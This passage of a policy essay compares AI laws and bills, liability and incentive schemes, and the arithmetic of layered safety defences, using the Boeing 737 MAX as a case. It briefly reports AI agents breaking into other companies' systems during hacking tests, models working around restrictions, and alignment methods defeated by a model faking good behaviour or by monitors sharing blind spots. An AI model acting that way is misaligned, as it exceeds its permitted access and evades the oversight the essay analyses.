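| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
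| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence | No |

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass both state laws and a third in Illinois, all of which he calls transparency legislation. California's law requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, but a company with lax rules can comply as easily as one with strict rules.

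The fines also differ greatly in size. At its second-quarter revenue rate of more than $11.5 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by just 1%, the company would gain nearly $9 million, far more than California's fine for one violation. The EU's maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion on a year's sales at the same rate, which is too much for any company to treat as a routine expense.

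California's definition of a frontier model is also a problem because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. If he counts operations as the law does, the duty to publish a report with each new model doesn't cover them. Anthropic publishes reports anyway, but a less willing company could deliberately stay below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition each year, starting by January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI policy across the country and abroad.

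### The first investigations

On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) describes a likely defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests during which the break-ins happened. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that a test no longer qualifies once the model is inside another company's computers. If the defence succeeds, the Act won't cover the stage of development at which the break-ins happened.

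The US Federal Trade Commission is relying on a much older law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

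A ban on deception can make a company's safety promises more believable, because breaking them becomes an offence. But if enforcement targets only deception, cautious lawyers have a reason to make the next safety framework vaguer, so that the company has fewer promises to break. The agency can also act against unfair practices, whether or not the company made a promise. In either case, it generally can't fine a first offender. It usually has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company violates the order.

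Punishing companies for incidents they report themselves could also discourage reporting. Suppose Anthropic would be fined the full $1.4 billion for an incident it reported, and a hidden incident had a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding the incident would then cut the expected fine to $140 million. The EU's cap prevents a regulator from offsetting this with a fine ten times larger for concealment, so a regulator that wants honest reports has to be noticeably lenient with companies that report.

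### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
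|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Does it set a binding standard? | No | It requires approval before each release | Yes, one written by the government |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government limit speed? | Not directly | Not directly | Yes |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

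A power to block releases makes rushing less profitable, because a company that rushes may end up with a model it can't sell. It has much less effect on a model the company never planned to sell, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", which can still speed up the next round of research. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use too. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into new models. The center could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These are the most important powers if Gan is right that safety controls achieve little without a limit on speed.

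The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be 6 to 12 months away.

The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). All three bills now leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. In June, Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill that would have overridden state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported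 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on another draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws.

None of this is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes two professors who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress enacts and thinks Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire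 outside safety auditors by 31 December. The White House can issue such an instruction faster than Congress can pass a statute, but the next official can withdraw it just as quickly.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals have become much stricter. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore supported transparency. By June 2026 he wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing of large models and a power to block or reverse a release. In November he set out five principles, two of which concern speed.

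1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block releases, internal use and even training.
3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
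5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the fourth principle, he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, instead of the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

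The gain is small because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose that model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them 2.2 times as fast. They would then lose only five or six days of progress by waiting 60 days. These losses add up over several generations of models, but Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. A linear extrapolation from their two results gives about six months for a 90-day wait.

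A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, both the rule and the fifth principle would need a measure of capability that adds the steps together.

### A cap on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project proposes a government cap on each company's assessed risk, but estimates that the cap would still leave a 40% risk of catastrophe.

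To stay under a risk cap, a company could choose to slow down, tighten its monitoring or find a better way to train its models. A company with better safety methods could go faster than its rivals without breaking the cap, so competition would give companies a reason to invest in safety research.

But the assessors would have to produce a risk estimate that nobody can yet defend. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and still found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment. If one competent assessor puts a company's risk at 2% and another puts it at 20%, a 5% cap would let the company proceed under the first estimate and stop it under the second, and the company will argue for the first. The government would also have to limit the combined risk from all companies. Three companies that each pose an independent 5% risk together pose a risk of about 14%, and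 a fourth would raise it to almost 19%.

### Damages, and the company that cannot pay them

A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes without knowing how to build a safe model. The company then has a reason to find out how. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can take a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.5% of the harm an accident would cause to the public. If the company has to pay for all the harm, the precaution should be worth the same amount to the company, as long as the harm doesn't exceed the $100 billion it has to lose.

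| Harm if the accident happens | What the precaution is worth to the public | The most the company would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

Liability works perfectly in the first two rows. In the last row, the company would refuse to spend $600 million on something worth $50 billion to everyone else. Fines have the same limit. In practice, liability weakens sooner than the table suggests, because victims must also prove which company's model caused the damage, and a severe enough disaster might leave no functioning court to hear their case.

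Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from claims. Both men want liability alongside regulation because neither thinks it is enough alone. The SAFE AI Act draft would go further in one respect, making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

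Under a rule based on fault, a company's liability depends largely on what counts as reasonable care. A company can defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do, but that is a poor standard if competition has led all of them to take too little care. American courts don't have to accept this defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

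The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took that risk. If one accident in a thousand of some kind would turn into a disaster costing $1 trillion, each of the other 999 would carry about $1 billion in extra damages, collected while the company could still pay. The proposal is meant for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, but a court would have to decide whether the chance of disaster was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the damages would differ a thousandfold.

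Compulsory insurance is another way to charge developers for risk before harm occurs. An insurer that charges less for a well-tested model gives the developer a reason to test. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the case in the last row of the table would bankrupt them too.

The American nuclear industry covers large accidents through a shared fund. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $16 billion in all. A similar fund wouldn't make an AI company lose more than it owns, so the last column of the table would stay the same. But its rivals would also lose money if it had an accident, which would give them a reason to check on it.

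### Paying companies to be careful

Taxes and subsidies can make safety work cheaper instead of making it more expensive to rush. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI laboratories spend tens or even hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

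Suppose a safety project costs a company 100 and brings it 70 in better sales and fewer accidents. The company won't do it. With a 40% credit, the project costs the company only 60, so it goes ahead, and the public pays 40 for whatever protection outsiders get. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favor the credit mainly for a political reason, which is that a government afraid of losing to China might reject any rule that makes capability research less profitable, and a credit for safety doesn't reduce those profits.

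The proposal has two limitations. In Gan's model, companies that devote more computing power to safety respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The tax authority would also have to distinguish safety research from other work. Anthropic, for example, would have reason to claim the whole month it spent removing loopholes from its training tasks, although that work also benefited its customers.

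Subsidies can even backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, raising the price of computing power for everyone makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with scale than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single company can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because that company gets far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead. A subsidy to a company that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps too, but if the company is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes the race more dangerous. A government that wanted to back the most responsible developer would therefore have to be sure that developers differed greatly in their concern for safety.

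### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes the race safer by lowering enmity between competitors, but this leaves open why a company would sign one.

Bova and colleagues find that a leader can gain by giving away most of the prize. In the earlier case, a leader with full enmity and a lead of 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.3, so it has a 70% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.3. Suppose it values a dollar given to good causes half as much as a dollar kept. If every company pledges about 82% of the prize, the leader no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead, and disaster becomes impossible in the model. The leader keeps 18% of the prize and values the donated 82% at half, so its payoff rises to about 0.59.

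Companies are also more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. In a mild race between two companies, each should pledge to donate the whole prize only if it values a donated dollar at least about 60% as much as a dollar it keeps. In the harshest two-company race described earlier, with public capabilities and a 67% risk, that threshold falls to 17%, because each company expects to gain so little without the pledge.

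No developer wants to sign the clause alone, so Bova and colleagues would have it take effect only once every competitor has joined. Any single developer, possibly a Chinese one, could then block it. Enforcement is harder still, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to obstruct the court that is supposed to collect the money. The results also depend on the assumptions that safety responds very strongly to enmity between developers and that directors value a dollar for charity about half as much as a dollar for their own shareholders.

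### When a penalty only slows useful work

Regulation can also make things worse. *To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2020) uses a model to examine when it would. In the model, companies race to a prize and copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Those that skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends the results.

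Suppose careless companies are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the prize is close. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, two careless companies do better than two careful ones because they reach the prize sooner, so a penalty for carelessness only slows them down. Between 33% and 78%, every company would be better off if all were careful, but all end up careless because a careless company has such a large advantage over a careful rival. A penalty helps them in this range. Above 78%, companies are careful without one.

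When the prize is far away, companies care more about their sales in each round. Say a market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and customers discover and reject a careless company's product half the time. With a 10% risk of disaster, two careless companies would earn about 1.35 each, while two careful ones would earn 1 each. But if only one company is careful, it earns 1.8 and its rival about 1.1, so caution spreads anyway. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position should encourage innovation, even when it is unsafe.

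Both results count only what the companies gain and lose. Outsiders would be unlikely to agree that companies taking a 30% risk of disaster are better left unpenalized. If a disaster in the first race did the rest of the world harm worth nine times the prize, penalties would start to help at a risk of about 3% instead of 33%. The model still gives reason for caution about penalties on products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, and about rules that cover all of AI because a few models are dangerous.

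In a later paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues compared penalties with rewards for careful companies. Penalties could hold back useful work when the risk was low, but rewards did not. This favours rewards such as tax credits when officials are unsure how dangerous a technology is, although somebody has to pay for them.

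Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that less regulation is needed when a few companies have many more connections than the rest, because those few can influence everybody. A government might then get most of the benefit by regulating a few companies. But the leading AI developers all compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original model, where this advantage disappears.

### Who writes the rules, and who can leave

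Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. The companies have that information, so they help write the rules, and may write them to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

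According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same thresholds to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and report. They are much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a model, because officials would have to show beforehand that harm on that scale was likely.

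Anthropic's public proposals are stricter. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework in which a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, and federal law could override state law only if it were at least as strict. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He may have changed his mind on his own or because of the criticism. Either way, lawmakers should judge the company at least as much by the text it gives them privately as by its essays.

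Size thresholds help keep rules from favouring established companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups don't have to hire compliance staff to meet them.

Companies can also respond to a strict law by moving, but they still have to follow laws on sales wherever they sell. The AI Act, for example, applies to a model built in Texas as soon as its developer sells it in France. To avoid the law, the developer would have to give up the market, as Meta partly did in 2024 when it withheld its new multimodal models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. A law on training or internal use is easier to escape, because a data centre can be in another country. This is a problem for the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's principles, which go beyond existing law on training and internal use.

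The same objection applies to developers who were never under American law. Amodei wants to slow them down as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres and protecting model weights from theft. Mowshowitz supports the three export-control measures that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Their success depends on enforcement, which already has gaps. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

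## Do stacked protections hold when all of them face the same pressure?

Every measure described so far has gaps. Smugglers get around export controls, boards can learn of launches too late, and inspectors may be unable to make anyone fix the faults they find. People who favour a holistic approach usually accept these gaps and rely on each measure to catch dangers that others miss. This works only if the measures don't tend to fail at the same time.

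### The arithmetic of Swiss cheese

The psychologist James Reason pictured defence in depth as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a layer of protection and the holes are its flaws. Some holes are mistakes by people doing the work, such as pilots or nurses. Others are weaknesses that managers or designers left behind years earlier. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that, in Reason's picture, the holes open and close at random, and harm gets through when they happen to line up.

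Layers are independent if one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. The chance that they all fail is then the product of their individual chances of failing, so four layers that each miss one danger in ten will together miss one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a launch deadline is close 2% of the time, and that every layer then misses half the dangers, because testers skip the slow tests and reviewers skim. The chance that all four fail becomes

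0.98 × 0.1⁴ + 0.02 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.00135,

or about one in 740. That is over 13 times higher than before, and about 93% of the failures happen in the 2% of the time when a deadline is close. The numbers are only an illustration, and they may flatter a company in a tight race. If a deadline were close 20% of the time, one danger in 80 would get through.

Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each layer's average failure rate over a year rises only from 10% to 10.8%. Multiplying those averages would suggest that one danger in 7,350 gets through, which is a tenth of the true rate.

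The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which improvements are worth most.

| Change to the four layers | Dangers that get through, per million |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,348 |
| Halve every layer's failure rate when no deadline is close | 1,256 |
| Halve the time spent close to a deadline | 724 |
| Replace one layer with a layer that always misses 20%, deadline or not | 696 |
| Add a fifth layer that deadlines weaken like the rest | 635 |
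| Shield one of the four layers from deadlines | 348 |

Making every layer twice as good in ordinary weeks barely reduces the risk. A fifth layer would cut the risk tenfold if all the layers were independent, but here it cuts it only by about half. Shielding one existing layer from deadlines reduces the risk more than adding a new one, and even a rather poor layer is a good replacement if deadlines don't affect it.

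Few people who recommend layers calculate how much protection each one adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### How protections wear away

The deadline in this example arrives suddenly, but cost pressure can also weaken protections slowly. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described people as working within three limits, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and an accident. Managers push away from bankruptcy and tired staff push away from overwork, so everyday adjustments move everyone towards an accident.

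Defence in depth makes the limit of safe operation harder to see. If one of several protections lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody learns of the lapse. How much risk one department can safely take then depends on which protections other departments have let lapse. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

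Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to people in separate parts of the business, who decided on loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see how little safety margin the others had left.

Rasmussen attributes both Bhopal and Chernobyl to cost pressure in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this explanation badly because a Soviet state plant had no competitor, though its managers had targets to meet. He also worked backwards from disasters, so his work can't show how many organisations drift just as far without having one. His claim that lapses can have no visible effect is easier to accept, because Anthropic's gap in its protections against biological weapons lasted eleven months without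 one, although no published source attributes the gap to cost pressure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people who do notice a lapse may still accept it. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes how hot gas damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before the fatal one, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and saw the next shuttle return safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Most people involved were following NASA's rules, so an auditor checking for broken rules would have found little to report.

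AI developers could slip in the same way if their staff came to see working around restrictions as mere "persistence". Anthropic used that word for most of the behaviour it disclosed in October 2026, though it treated the behaviour as a fault.

Added protections can also cause accidents, which Reason's arithmetic doesn't account for. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that in some systems so many parts interact, and so quickly, that nobody can foresee every combination of faults. A safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Something similar happened in AI when Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests of how dangerous their hacking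 skills were.

It also does not account for accidents in which every part works as specified. The engineer Nancy Leveson often uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines in mid-air. The legs normally produced such a jolt, and the software met its specification.

Leveson, like Rasmussen, treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody has to know the state of the whole system and the limits it must stay within, and have the power to keep it there. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's model, by contrast, as a "chain-of-event" model, which explains an accident as a series of events, each leading to the next. Researchers have tried Leveson's method of analysis on AI systems, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*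 (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen in the most complex systems. Rasmussen was more hopeful, but he doubted the usual remedies. In his view, a safety campaign works only while someone keeps pushing it, and people tend to use up any extra safety margin, much as companies in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible so that people could learn to work near them. This requires good measurements, and he warned that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." AI developers don't yet have a good measure of how close they are to losing control of a model.

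### Six protections on one aeroplane

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are among the best-documented cases of one commercial aim weakening several protections. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus, so it updated a design from the 1960s. The new plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

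| Protection | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | Reveal a false reading from the first | MCAS acted on one sensor alone |
| Warning to the crew | Tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed | It didn't work on most of the planes, and Boeing kept delivering them after it knew |
| Pilots | Recognise the fault and switch the system off | Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed |
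| Safety classification | Bring closer official scrutiny to dangerous systems | Boeing did not class MCAS as critical to safety |
| Boeing staff acting for the regulator | Pass concerns to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA |
| The FAA | Stop unsafe designs | Its managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts in several cases |

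If each of the six protections had failed independently one time in ten, all six would have failed together one time in a million. But two almost new planes crashed within five months, each after a faulty sensor set off MCAS and the pilots could not recover. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing had earlier found that one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, a condition the pilot called catastrophic.

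The strongest evidence of a common cause is an internal Boeing email from 2013 that described a plan to present MCAS as part of an older system to avoid tougher certification and more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. The same wish to save time and money therefore weakened the regulator's scrutiny, the pilots' knowledge and the in-house check meant to protect both.

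The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote their published report with hindsight, and they don't trace all six failures to competition. Some of what went wrong had nothing to do with competition from Airbus. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what to do, and they landed safely. Their captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved them, so the next crew did not know about it.

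The 737 MAX case does not show that layers always fail under competition. Airline safety kept improving for decades after American carriers began to compete harder, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspected them. With the 737 MAX, however, the FAA had come to depend on Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much of its certification work to industry, and 49% did not expect anyone to act on safety concerns. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did. Those authorities had relied on American certification until then, but Boeing had less influence over them.

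AI companies differ from aircraft makers in many ways, and nobody has investigated an AI catastrophe. But there is some reason to expect the lesson to carry over. According to *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, accident investigations in different industries have found similar causes behind very different events.

### Layers around an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defence in depth and compares it to fighting an infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. A developer might combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with input and output filters and monitoring for misuse. The report defines defence in depth as using "independent" layers, but it doesn't measure how independent any developer's layers are. It also says that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited. Attacks designed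 to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often, and attackers deliberately search for weaknesses that line up across layers rather than finding them by chance.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is one of the first attempts to find out which safety techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai start with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail at once in one of ten billion cases, but the risk stays at 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai then compare seven ways of training or adjusting a model against seven conditions in which such methods might fail.

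The three cheapest methods share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai, very advanced AI could defeat the first method, because people could no longer judge its answers, and a sudden jump in abilities could defeat the other two. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if checking a task is about as hard as doing it. They could also fail if a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations, or if later training on something narrow makes its general behaviour worse.

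Two of the other methods have fewer weaknesses, and mostly different ones. One would build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, though this system would probably be less capable. The other would have people break hard tasks into steps that weaker AIs can do, then train a stronger AI on the results, but this needs a great deal of human work. Dung and Mai think that private laboratories are unlikely to accept these drawbacks because of "the risk of falling behind", and suggest public funding.

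If this is right, competition affects which safety layers a company builds as well as how carefully it maintains them. A company in a race picks the cheap layers, which tend to have the same weaknesses because they all build on the same standard way of training a model. This would happen even if launch deadlines never interfered with the work.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai chose the techniques and conditions themselves. Two methods that are both weak against deception might still miss different deceptions, so a shared weakness does not prove that they fail together. Dung and Mai also find one promising pair among methods of moderate cost. In one, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and in the other, researchers alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. Together they cover almost every weakness on the list, but nobody yet knows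 whether the debates would work in a leading model.

Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and outside tests, which could fill some of the gaps. But monitors can fail for the same reason as the models they watch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts of Claude's behaviour. That was probably the only practical way to read so many, but the results would not show a blind spot that the reviewing model shared with the model under review.

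### What makes a layer independent

A deadline can weaken a protection in four ways. The person who wants the launch may be able to switch the protection off. Its budget may shrink when sales fall or a rival pulls ahead. Someone who gains from the launch may control the pay or promotion of the people who run it. And it may rely on information from the layer it is supposed to back up, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. A layer is independent to the extent that different people control it, fund it, pay its staff and supply its information.

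Protections run by different organisations can all weaken under the same pressure, as three outside checks on shipowners did during the shipping slump of the 1980s. Rasmussen found that competition in the depressed market had neutralised both insurers and national authorities. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that check whether ships are sound.

The table applies the test to the main measures proposed for AI.

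| Measure | Who can weaken it | Who pays | Where its information comes from | How a launch deadline affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitors and internal tests | The developer | The developer | The developer's records | Directly |
| Frontier safety framework, with a risk officer who can refuse | The developer's leaders | The developer | Internal tests | Directly |
| Board committee or trust | Directors, and partly shareholders | The developer | Mostly the managers | Less, but it sees what hurried staff prepare |
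| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by ending their access | Not settled | Their own reading of records, and staff | Less, while access lasts |
| Government tests with a power to block | Officials and lawmakers | Taxpayers | Its own tests and company documents | Little, unless the government is racing too |
| Liability | Courts and lawmakers | The developer, after the harm | Evidence from accidents | Little, but it acts late |
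| Protections run by others, such as checks on orders for DNA | Their owners | Their owners or the public | The orders themselves | Hardly at all |

The first two rows fail on all four counts, and the third fails on most of them. If a company lists them as three layers, they should count as closer to one and a half. The White House accord has the same weakness because three of its four layers are inside the company.

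The protection in the last row holds up best. A firm that makes DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences, regardless of which AI model the customer used or how rushed its developer was. Such firms have commercial pressures of their own, but these don't rise whenever an AI company is about to launch. The spam filter that caught the false tip in Philadelphia was an independent layer in this sense, though nobody had planned it as one.

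Money for such protections is scarce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions British government grants totaling up to £4 million for projects to safeguard society's systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Each protection also addresses only one kind of harm, so checking DNA orders does nothing about a model that escapes from its test environment.

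A government that fears losing to China could weaken its protections all at once, including testing, liability rules and limits on speed, even if each belongs to a different agency. Foreign regulators then become more valuable, as they were with the 737 MAX. The European Union can keep a model off its market regardless of how worried the US government is about China.

If layers are so independent that they share no information, the people running one can't learn from what happened in another. The second Lion Air crew needed to know what the first had done. Leveson's approach also requires somebody to see the whole system, which is difficult when five organisations each hold part of the evidence. A reasonable compromise is for outsiders to collect their own evidence and then share their findings with everyone who relies on them. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings limit this sharing,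 even if there are good reasons for them.

The table lists only layers of protection, so it leaves out a joint slowdown. A slowdown would make close deadlines rarer, which would change the value of every layer. In the earlier example, a fifth layer cuts the risk by about half when a deadline is close 2% of the time. If deadlines were close only 0.1% of the time, the same layer would cut the risk by about three quarters.
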